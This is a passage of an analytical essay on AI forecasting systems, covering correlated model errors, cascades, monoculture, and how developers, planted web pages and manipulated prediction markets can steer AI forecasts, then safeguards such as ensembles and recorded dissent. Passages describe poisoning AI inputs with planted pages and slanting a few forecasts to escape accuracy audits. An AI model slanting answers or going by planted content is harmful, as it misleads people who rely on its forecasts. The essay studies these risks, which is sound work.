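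Researchers can remove luck from the test by asking questions that already have answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been unbiased and independent. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error almost unchanged. A reader who saw only the final answers would have taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

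*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the similarity to training. Developers commonly adjust a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. After this step, the error correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one.

| Study | Questions | Correlation, same model | Correlation, different models | Ten different models count as |
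|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Real events | Not measured | 0.77 (raised by luck) | 1.3 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough quantities | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Begin and colleagues also ran a simulated prediction market in which ten copies of one model traded. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, and forty copies did no better than ten. This is discouraging for Alexander's hope that hundreds of AI agents could bet on every question, at least if most of them run on the same model. But the test used quiz questions designed around popular misconceptions, and models that learned from the same internet are most likely to make the same mistakes on such questions.

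More accurate models may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key.

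None of these tests used forecasting systems with search. The closest is *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), in which the forecasting company Mantic tested five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. The models read collected research before answering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while xAI's Grok 4 differed more. Grok ranked third in accuracy, but removing it hurt the accuracy of the best five-forecast team the most. GPT-5 and Gemini were almost interchangeable. The study has no margins of error, and Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the exact rankings may not be reliable.

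Other studies suggest that a few well-chosen models are worth combining. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest one in 11 of 16 comparisons on ForecastBench, but adding more models didn't reliably help. Some of those wins may be luck, since there were 1,121 pairs to choose from. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used a statistical method to choose weights for 15 models without search access. The method gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to models with accurate forecasts. But the combined forecast scored 0.241 on new questions, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

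The missing study would compare the errors of the leading systems of late 2026, equipped with their search tools, with those of skilled people on the same questions. To reduce the effect of luck, it could include numerical questions such as vote shares, or compare each forecast with a good market's price shortly before the outcome instead of with the outcome.

### Why ten chatbots agreed

Forecasters can agree because they used the same source, because they share a bias or because the evidence is clear. Wheeler's test illustrates each on a small scale. All ten chatbots he asked predicted that the Democrats would win the 2026 midterms. They had used polls and betting markets, so he asked them again and told them to ignore polls, markets and forecasting sites.

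All ten chatbots still favored the Democrats to win the House, with probabilities from 68% to 92%. The president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the previous 20 midterms, and the Republican majority was very small. The chatbots could reach the same answer in a different way, which suggests that they agreed because the evidence was clear.

On the Senate, six of the ten switched to favoring the Republicans, with probabilities of 55% to 65%. Their earlier unanimity had evidently come from the polls and markets, and Wheeler described it as a single opinion repeated ten times. The six gave similar reasons for switching, namely that the Democrats needed to gain four seats and that most of the Republican seats at stake were in safely Republican states.

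The Democrats won the Senate, so the shared source made the chatbots more accurate. It would have made all ten wrong if the polls had been badly off. The six that switched may have had a shared bias towards the usual pattern of Senate elections, but one failed 60% forecast doesn't prove bias. Showing bias would take many questions on which they all missed in the same direction.

Some of the chatbots made factual errors. Meta's used the 2024 electoral map, and another predicted that the Democrats would gain the governorship of Maine, which they already held. Three predicted that the number of Democratic governors would stay at 24, but the party won a majority of governorships, according to *The End of an Era* (2026).

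Wheeler's test was informal, with one answer from each chatbot in each round. Telling a model to ignore polls also doesn't remove the polling information it already has, and Perplexity's chatbot still had the live figures in its input. Turning off search may not remove a shared source either, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that training data can contain human forecasts of the same event. Giving each system different evidence works better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that AI forecasters with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their views more than those with identical evidence.

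### Giving a public forecast too much weight

Even people with good information of their own can rely too heavily on a public forecast. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin explained why in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everyone sees the same public forecast and has some private information. People want to be right, but they also want to do what others do, like traders who need to guess where the market will go. The public forecast helps with both aims, since people can use it to judge both the state of the world and how others are likely to act.

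Let $a$ be the precision of the public forecast and $b$ the precision of each person's private information, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. Let $c$ be how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1. The weight they give the public forecast is

$$\frac{a}{a + (1-c)\,b}.$$

If a public forecast and a person's private information are equally precise, someone who cares only about being right gives each half the weight. Someone who cares equally about matching others gives the public forecast two thirds. Private errors differ between people and largely cancel out, but an error in the public forecast moves everyone in the same direction. Morris and Shin proved that people's decisions can become less accurate on average when the public forecast improves, because people then rely on it even more.

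Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this result requires extreme conditions. People have to care more about matching others than about being right, and the public forecast must have less than an eighth of the precision of their private information, which would make its typical error nearly three times as large. Svensson also showed that publishing a forecast is better than publishing nothing whenever it is at least as precise as what people already know.

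Svensson's reply is convincing for most AI forecasts. Few voters know more about a distant war than a system that has read hundreds of reports. Some hospital managers may know more about their own wards, but probably not eight times as much. The model also assumes that matching others does society no good. When matching does help, as when neighbouring towns plan an evacuation together, a public forecast is even more valuable. But the calculation averages everyone's errors, so it gives no extra weight to a disaster in which everyone is wrong on the same day.

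### How private evidence disappears

A shared forecast can also stop people from learning what others know. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people choose one after another and see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose everyone's private evidence is right 70% of the time. If the first two people choose the same option, the third should follow them even if their own evidence points the other way. The third choice then reveals nothing about that person's evidence, so the fourth person should follow too, as should everyone after them. About a quarter of such sequences settle on the wrong option. If 101 people voted on their private evidence instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

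An AI forecast can start a cascade before anyone has chosen. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each person's evidence 70%. Someone whose evidence contradicts the AI should still think it has a 63% chance of being right, because

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

Everyone therefore reasonably follows the AI, so the group is right only as often as the AI is, just as Condorcet's voters were right only as often as the one voter they all copied.

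Cascades are fragile because a little new public evidence can reverse them. They also depend on people showing only their choices. An official who says "the AI's answer is 80% likely, but my own evidence brings that down to 63%" has revealed that evidence, and others can add theirs to it. Stating probabilities could therefore protect against cascades, as long as people publish their own numbers rather than repeating the AI's.

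Experiments on human groups show that who influences whom affects the group's accuracy. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their average didn't get more accurate. In 2017, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that discussion made the average more accurate in groups where everybody had equally many contacts, because people with good estimates changed them less. If one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad.

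An AI forecaster that everyone consults is in the position of that central person. It is probably much more accurate than a random member of the group, which makes the drift less worrying than in Becker's experiment. But the forecaster also reduces the influence of the people with the best private estimates.

### The same judge for every decision

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse results once everyone adopts it, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture. In their model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each can rank them with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list, whereas its own recruiter might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated. Under some conditions, each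 firm is right to use the algorithm given what the other is doing, yet they hire worse people overall than if neither had used it.

The simulated job market in Kim and colleagues suggests that using different models only partly protects against shared errors. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap is evidence of error. But the result supports Véliz's worry about the applicant whom every employer's software rejects.

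If every aid agency uses the same AI to rank countries by their risk of famine, a country whose risk it underestimates may get no help from any of them. Agencies with their own analysts would probably not all overlook the same country.

### Knowledge collapse

The loss of diversity discussed so far concerns evidence people already have, but some recent models suggest that people may also stop collecting more. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson assumes that AI mostly returns mainstream views and leaves out unusual ones, and that looking beyond it costs people more. In the standard version of his simulation, making AI content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. People can avoid this if they recognise the value of unusual views and keep looking for them.

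*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, describes a different mechanism. When people work out what to do in their own situation, they also add a little to what everyone knows. If an AI gives them good enough advice, they stop making the effort. Shared knowledge then shrinks, although good decisions still depend on it. Beyond some point, more accurate advice can leave society worse off.

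These are theoretical models, and nobody has shown such a collapse in forecasting, though it is easy to imagine how one could happen. Preseen's system could use Ethiopian election results only because officials had published them. If editors get their outlook from a forecast, a local journalist might stop writing the reports that an AI would otherwise use. This loss could go unnoticed for years on ordinary questions, where official statistics are enough, and then matter a great deal in a crisis.

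### Accuracy against diversity

Aitchison and colleagues use an identity that shows when giving up diversity for accuracy improves a group's forecast. The Brier score of the group's average forecast equals its members' average score minus the spread of their forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the group's average. Unlike the error correlation, the spread doesn't depend on how events happen to turn out.

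Suppose ten analysts have an average score of 0.20, where lower is better, and typically differ from the group's average forecast by 20 percentage points. Their spread is 0.20 squared, or 0.04, and subtracting it from their average score gives the group a score of 0.16. An AI that scores 0.18 is better than the typical analyst, but if all ten copy it, the group's score worsens to 0.18. If the AI scores 0.12, copying it improves the group's score. Douven warns that the identity doesn't prove more diversity always helps, because adding wild guesses increases the spread but also makes the members less accurate on average.

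For the general public, the gain in accuracy from a good AI forecaster probably outweighs the lost diversity on most questions, because ordinary people's forecasts are much less accurate and their errors were never fully independent. But if skilled forecasters on a team are already as accurate as the AI, they would only lose the benefit of averaging their forecasts by copying it.

A society can also be worse off with more accurate forecasts if their errors are shared. Suppose 100 regions each decide whether to stock up for an epidemic that is coming. With independent forecasts that are wrong 20% of the time, about 20 regions will be unprepared, and almost never more than 35. With a shared AI that is wrong 10% of the time, only 10 regions will be unprepared on average, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 will be. If prepared regions can lend supplies to their neighbours, the independent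 forecasts are much safer.

This makes human forecasters more valuable than their scores suggest. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared people's and GPT-5's predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, and found that their errors had a correlation of only 0.22. GPT-5 was much less accurate than the people and added little to their forecasts, so the figure may not apply to questions on which AI does well. Suppose a government already has an AI forecaster. Adding an equally accurate AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first one's would cut the squared error by 20%. If the correlation between human and AI errors is still about 0.2, adding a human whose squared error is 50% larger than the AI's would cut it by about 25%.

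Some direct evidence supports mixing people and AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of 2 to 16 members, made up of people, AI models or both, and found that mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models.

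## Who can move the number

People can deliberately cause the errors that AI forecasters share. If voters, editors and ministries all follow the same few forecasts, anyone who wants to change their expectations can influence those forecasts instead of persuading millions of people. Véliz's argument about prediction as a form of power then applies to outsiders as well as to forecasters. A company or government can influence the model itself, and other people can influence the web pages and market prices it uses.

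### Developers and governments

The best-known case of political steering was easy to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The company said somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission. A few months earlier, users had found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An instruction to lower its estimates of the chance of a recession by ten points would be much harder to spot, because nobody knows what the estimates should have been.

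Governments can openly pressure AI companies to change their models' estimates. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a Chinese company could reasonably fear breaking those rules by publishing a high probability of a banking crisis. A July 2025 US executive order requires federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models, which leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral.

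A language model's answers to a political questionnaire are poor evidence of how it would forecast an election. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and their answers leaned left, as in earlier studies. But on actual Swiss referendums, the models agreed most with centrist parties. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

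Tests closer to forecasting do find slants. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), many models estimated that at least 60% to 80% of Americans viewed Kamala Harris favourably in 2024, when polls showed a nearly even split. Their errors about Trump were smaller and varied in direction from poll to poll. The models may have reproduced skewed training data. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) tested 20 models on politically disputed questions about the effects of economic policies. Seventeen were more accurate when the real effect was what supporters of government intervention would expect than when it was what free-market supporters would. The average gaps ranged from 8.5 to 14.2 percentage points, large enough to concern a finance minister who wants to forecast a policy's effects.

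Developers can also tilt probabilities without meaning to. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, so they measured

$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr).$$

A model that puts the chance of success at 65% and the chance of failure at 45% has a skew of 10 points towards optimism. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average skew of that size. Fourteen of the models skewed towards optimism, by 4 to 17 points. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 skewed towards pessimism, by 5 and 8 points respectively.

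Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training moved all four of Meta's Llama models towards optimism, by 15 to 41 points, and all five of Alibaba's Qwen models towards pessimism, by 6 to 16. A developer who wanted to tilt forecasts could presumably shift them at least as much. Users can't easily undo the tilt, since warning GPT-5.4 about it removed only about a third. The tests used invented scenarios without web search, and the tilt was towards good or bad news, not towards a political party. But a government that asks whether its policy will succeed could benefit from an optimistic model.

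### Pages written for machines

A forecasting system that searches the web depends on what other people publish there. The most studied attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year but has very few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In a broader test that August, chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, more of the chatbots started to search the web, and they stopped declining to answer.

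Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the first figure later that year. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of 416 answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard, which sells data to AI companies, starts from claims it knows to be false and includes leading questions, both of which raise its rates. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see. But people often want forecasts on the kind of narrow question that reputable outlets barely cover.

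A single web page can change what AI systems say about a subject nobody else has written about. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up article on his own website about his talent for eating hot dogs, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it.

A single sentence can change a model's estimate. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable sentence to a scenario, two models' estimates rose by 13 to 15 points, and one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. Some change was reasonable, because a sentence about a founder's ten years of experience, for example, is relevant to a company's chances. But a model that finds such a sentence online may have no way to check it. When a scenario stated a rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model gave that rate as its answer. A forecaster that reads 200 sources should be harder to sway, but there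 seems to be no published test of how the leading systems handle pages planted to influence them.

### Moving a market price

Many AI forecasts appear to follow prediction markets closely. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given. Dominus found that one of the top 30 entries on ForecastBench's leaderboard was within half a point of the market price in 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove that the system copied the price, but if it did, the danger from market manipulation depends on how long a manipulated price lasts.

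The effects of manipulating a prediction market can last for weeks, although many economists believed that other traders would quickly undo them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on the website Manifold. They randomly pushed each price up by five points, pushed it down by five or left it alone. This created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the raised and lowered groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after a month. After 60 days it was 5.9 points in the markets still open.

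Each bet cost at most about $2. At the time, people could only use Manifold's currency to donate to charity, and the average market had just 27 traders. A follow-up covered 110 markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. The bets in it cost about $16 on average and also had lasting effects, although prices seemed to recover faster.

Manipulation can last because some traders see a higher price and conclude that another trader knows something they don't. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the manipulated price change reversed within a week, compared with 23% in the others. The difference could be chance, but a real effect is plausible because Metaculus gave traders a separate estimate. An independent AI forecast could protect markets in the same way. An AI that copies the market price makes them more vulnerable, because a false price then appears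 to have a second source behind it.

A false price matters more if journalists repeat it. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 173.7 million trades with news coverage from 2024 and 2025. It found 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with a burst of one-sided trading. After such a move, journalists cited the market's odds about a third more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. A real event could have caused both the price move and the coverage, so this isn't evidence of manipulation.

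Ibrahim and Zaki then estimated how much money usually accompanies a five-point move and divided it by the share of moves that the press cites within a week. In the most obscure fifth of markets, the figures were $5,171 and 0.55%, or about $940,000 of trading per cited move. In the most prominent fifth, they were $56,927 and 6.93%, or about $820,000. The result for political markets was $455,000. The real cost to a manipulator would be lower, because they can later sell the contracts, and a campaign or a government could easily afford it.

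Obscure markets are cheap to move, but for now the press's lack of interest in them limits the damage. AI forecasters could remove that protection, because an AI asked about a coup in a small country will search for any estimate it can find, including the price in a thinly traded market that a journalist may never look at.

### Large traders in 2012 and 2024

One determined trader can distort the price even in a fairly busy market. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, then the largest exchange for bets on that election. One trader supplied about a quarter of the money bet on Mitt Romney over the campaign, and a third in the final two weeks. On election day, the trader's standing orders kept Romney's price near 30% for hours, while Barack Obama's chances rose on the rival exchange Betfair.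 The trader spent over $375,000 on this in 90 minutes. When the orders stopped at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price jumped to match Betfair's.

The trader lost almost $6.9 million. Rothschild and Sethi couldn't rule out that the trader sincerely expected Romney to win, but anyone who only wanted to bet on him could have done so more cheaply on Betfair. They think the trader more likely wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout. This probably failed, because observers compared prices on the two exchanges at the time and noticed the gap.

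According to Semafor, a Frenchman bet $45 million on Trump in 2024 through several accounts on Polymarket, where Trump's odds rose from 50% in early October to 61%. His motive seems to have been profit. He told the Wall Street Journal that his intent was "just making money" (Fortune, 2024), and Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation (another Fortune report, 2024). Trump won, and the trader reportedly made about $85 million.

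His money can't explain the whole rise. PredictIt limits the size of bets, and a commenter on the forum thread *Isn't this just someone rich, spending money to make it look like the market thinks Trump will win?* pointed out that Trump's lead grew there too, by about half as much as on Polymarket. But some PredictIt traders may have been following Polymarket. Trump's win also doesn't prove that 61% was the right price. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* notes that Polymarket had moved in step with Metaculus until these bets began.

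There is good evidence that markets become hard to manipulate as they grow large. Tsang and Yang, in *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market*, found that a standard measure of how far a trade moves the price fell from 0.53 to 0.01 as Polymarket's 2024 presidential market grew. The time it took for inconsistencies between related prices to shrink by half fell from hours to less than a minute.

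*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tests whether traders' politics biased the 2024 odds on Kalshi, which supplied the data. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to how their home areas voted. On an accuracy score where lower is better, markets got 0.166 to 0.185 in the national race (excluding PredictIt, which limits bets), and the leading poll-based models got 0.241 to 0.252. But these were daily forecasts of a single result, so they are weak evidence of which method is better. In 24 House races that attracted less than $250,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi.

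A busy market can still depend on very few people. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts provided 79% of the money. If most of them trade for profit, they will correct a false price on a presidential election, but they have much less reason to watch a market where they could win at most $50.

### Changing what counts as the outcome

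Bettors can also try to change the official answer. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, said that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he rewrote a report of an Iranian missile strike. Their bets depended on whether the missile had landed or Israel had intercepted it. Alexander says such threats are fairly rare, and that a bigger problem is people exploiting contracts whose terms don't match what everyone thinks they cover.

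In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, whose maps of Ukraine settled some Polymarket bets, said somebody had made an unauthorised edit to its map. The edit showed a Russian advance in a town shortly before a bet on that town settled. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a bettor was responsible.

Some prediction markets settle on a price that traders can move. In September 2024, users accused wealthy traders of moving the price in Polymarket's main presidential market to win a smaller, $4 million market that settled on that price, according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise over periods as short as five minutes. By March 2026 these bets attracted $30 to $40 million a day. Deep markets are harder to move but offer more to win, and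 the signs of manipulation were mostly in bitcoin, which had the most money at stake.

A bettor who gets a false outcome recorded cheats the other bettors. Because developers use settled questions to train and score AI forecasters, the false outcome also makes accurate forecasts look wrong.

### What accuracy scores can catch

The best reply to worries about bias is that slanting a forecast worsens the forecaster's accuracy score, whereas pundits aren't scored. If the real chance of an event is 50% and the forecaster says 70%, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.2², or 0.04. A company that did this on half its questions would worsen its average by 0.02, enough to lose its place among the leaders. Scoring therefore discourages companies from favouring one party on everything.

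It does much less to stop a company from altering a few important answers. Suppose a system answers 2,000 questions and shifts ten of them, all about one country's elections, from 50% to 70%. Its average score gets worse by

$$\frac{10 \times 0.04}{2000} = 0.0002.$$

If scores on single questions typically vary by 0.15, luck alone moves the average score over 2,000 unrelated questions by about 0.003, some 17 times as much as the slant does. An auditor who knew which ten questions to check wouldn't learn much either. On average, five of the events would happen instead of the seven forecast, but even if 70% were the honest estimate, five or fewer would happen 15% of the time. The auditor would need more than 40 such questions to have a good chance of detecting the slant.

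Cho and Koshiyama's method of asking about success and failure separately can reveal bias without waiting for outcomes. But it can't detect false estimates that are consistent with each other. A system that wrongly gives one party 70% and its rival 30% passes the test because the two add up to 100%.

A company could also enter an honest version of its system in forecasting competitions and give the public a slanted one. Scores also can't reflect a slant on questions that nobody can settle, such as how a tax cut would affect employment over twenty years.

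## Safeguards that keep forecasting plural

Accuracy scores are unlikely to reveal a slant that affects only a few questions, so anyone who relies on AI forecasts needs other protection. Most available safeguards draw on more than one judgement, which makes it harder for a single company, market or planted web page to determine the number that everybody uses. Epidemic forecasters, intelligence agencies and central banks have used several of these safeguards for years, but hardly anyone has tested them on AI forecasts.

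### Many forecasters

The largest trial of combining rival forecasts took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of American cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* records that by May 2022 the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models. Teams could use any data and method but had to submit forecasts in the same format. For deaths, each team gave 23 figures that described how likely different totals were.

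The common format made the forecasts easy to combine. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the Hub took the median of the teams' figures at each probability level. Suppose three teams gave figures of 800, 1,000 and 5,000 deaths, each thinking the actual number was equally likely to be above or below its figure. The combined forecast would use 1,000, while an average would be pulled up to about 2,270 by the one extreme team. From February 2021 the Hub also produced a second combined forecast, which gave more weight to models with good recent records.

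Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. One was the Hub's combined forecast, or ensemble, and another was a baseline that expected deaths to stay at the latest week's level. These are the results for six of the 28:

| Model | Error compared with baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
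|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble had the smallest error. Two single models nearly matched it, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which two those would be. The ensemble also beat the baseline in every location and ranked in the top half of models for more than three quarters of its forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Combining models doesn't guarantee success, since the model with the largest error was also called an ensemble.

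The ensemble did worst when people most needed it, tending to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period, so many probably missed the turning points for the same reason. A median also hides a correct warning from a minority of models. If five of 28 predict a surge, the median hardly moves. The Hub's public archive reduced this problem by letting anyone look up each team's forecast.

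An AI version of the Hub would be cheap, at perhaps $40 a question for five systems. The difficulty is finding five that make different mistakes, since ten similar models can count as fewer than two independent ones. There is a simple test for whether a newcomer is worth adding. Let $\sigma_G$ be the typical error of the existing group's average, $\sigma_N$ the newcomer's typical error and $r$ the correlation between the two. If neither is biased, giving the newcomer some weight reduces the group's error when

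$$r\,\sigma_N < \sigma_G.$$

If the group typically misses by 10 points, an equally accurate AI with a correlation of 0.9 barely passes, because 0.9 × 10 is 9, just under the group's 10. A human team that misses by 15 points, with a correlation of 0.2, passes easily, because 0.2 × 15 is 3, though an organiser who admitted only the most accurate forecasters would turn it away.

Using systems from different developers isn't enough to make an ensemble diverse. At least some members should work without seeing market prices, because otherwise they may all follow the same price. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve had finished raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their estimates and turned out to be right. Good Judgment chose an example that favours its own product, but an ensemble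 whose members all copied the futures market would have made the same mistake as the market. Members could also start from different evidence, with one system using only official statistics and another reading local reporting in the original language.

An ensemble can include forecasts from people as well as models. *Chimeric forecasting* describes a study in which crowds on two forecasting sites predicted the same Covid-19 figures as the models in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, so that researchers could combine the two kinds of forecast. A health ministry could ask its own epidemiologists and several AI systems to forecast the same figures, then combine the results.

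### Recorded dissent

A combined figure doesn't show whether forecasters disagreed, or why. An average of 10% across ten AI-drafted forecasts could mean that all ten gave 10%, or that nine gave 5% and one gave 55% because it drew on a report that the others missed. In the second case, a minister should want to read the report.

American intelligence estimates have long printed the objections of agencies that disagree with the main judgement. In October 2002 an estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected in the text that the evidence was inadequate, and it was right. But the public version released that month left out the bureau's objection, so it could not help the public judge the claim.

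The estimate also gave a level of confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. The estimate and the attacks of September 2001 prompted Congress to require reviews of analysts' methods in 2004, and the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The standards require analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies and to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have a large impact. An independent ombuds hears their complaints about political pressure.

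The directive also ties words to percentages. Britain's intelligence analysts use a similar scale:

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
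| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Either scale would have improved on David Sencer's "strong possibility" of swine flu in 1976. But two agencies could both call a war "unlikely" on the American scale when one means 21% and the other 44%, and readers would miss a disagreement that the directive is meant to show them. Publishing the numbers avoids this and lets people score the analysts. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked about 1,500 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit that used numerical probabilities, and found them well calibrated and slightly too cautious.

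Britain's reforms came from a similar failure. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) reports that a committee under Lord Butler found "serious flaws" in the intelligence used to justify the invasion. The government's public dossier of September 2002 was based mainly on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee but left out many of their warnings about thin evidence. Tony Blair's government accepted Butler's conclusions in full, according to the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The government later appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis to set common standards and training. The Joint Intelligence Committee still generally agrees on a single text, so British readers depend more on its wording to detect doubt.

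It is hard to show that any of these reforms made estimates more accurate, because much of the record is secret. They take up analysts' time and make reports longer. They also do little when every agency overlooks the same thing, and that problem would be extreme if one AI system produced both the main estimate and the "dissent". A useful dissent has to come from someone with different evidence or a different method.

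### Ranges, scenarios and conditions

A forecaster can also avoid giving a single number. For a quantity such as deaths, a range is easy to score. If a forecaster gives a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, one standard rule is

$$\text{score} = \text{width of the range} + 40 \times \text{distance by which the outcome misses it},$$

where a lower score is better. A range of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if the outcome falls inside it, but 500 if there are 210 deaths. A range of 50 to 250 scores 200 either way. The rule therefore penalises both vagueness and false precision, and Cramer and colleagues used a weighted combination of such scores for the Covid-19 models.

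If an AI puts the chance of a coup at 20% to 40%, nobody can later check whether the real chance was in that range, because they see only whether the coup happened. A probability range is still useful if it shows how far several forecasters disagree, but somebody should publish a single combined figure beside it so that the forecast can be scored.

In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which surrounded a central forecast with widening bands of probability. After inflation rose far above its forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank abolish fan charts, put less emphasis on the central forecast and publish alternative scenarios beside it, showing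 how the economy might develop under different assumptions.

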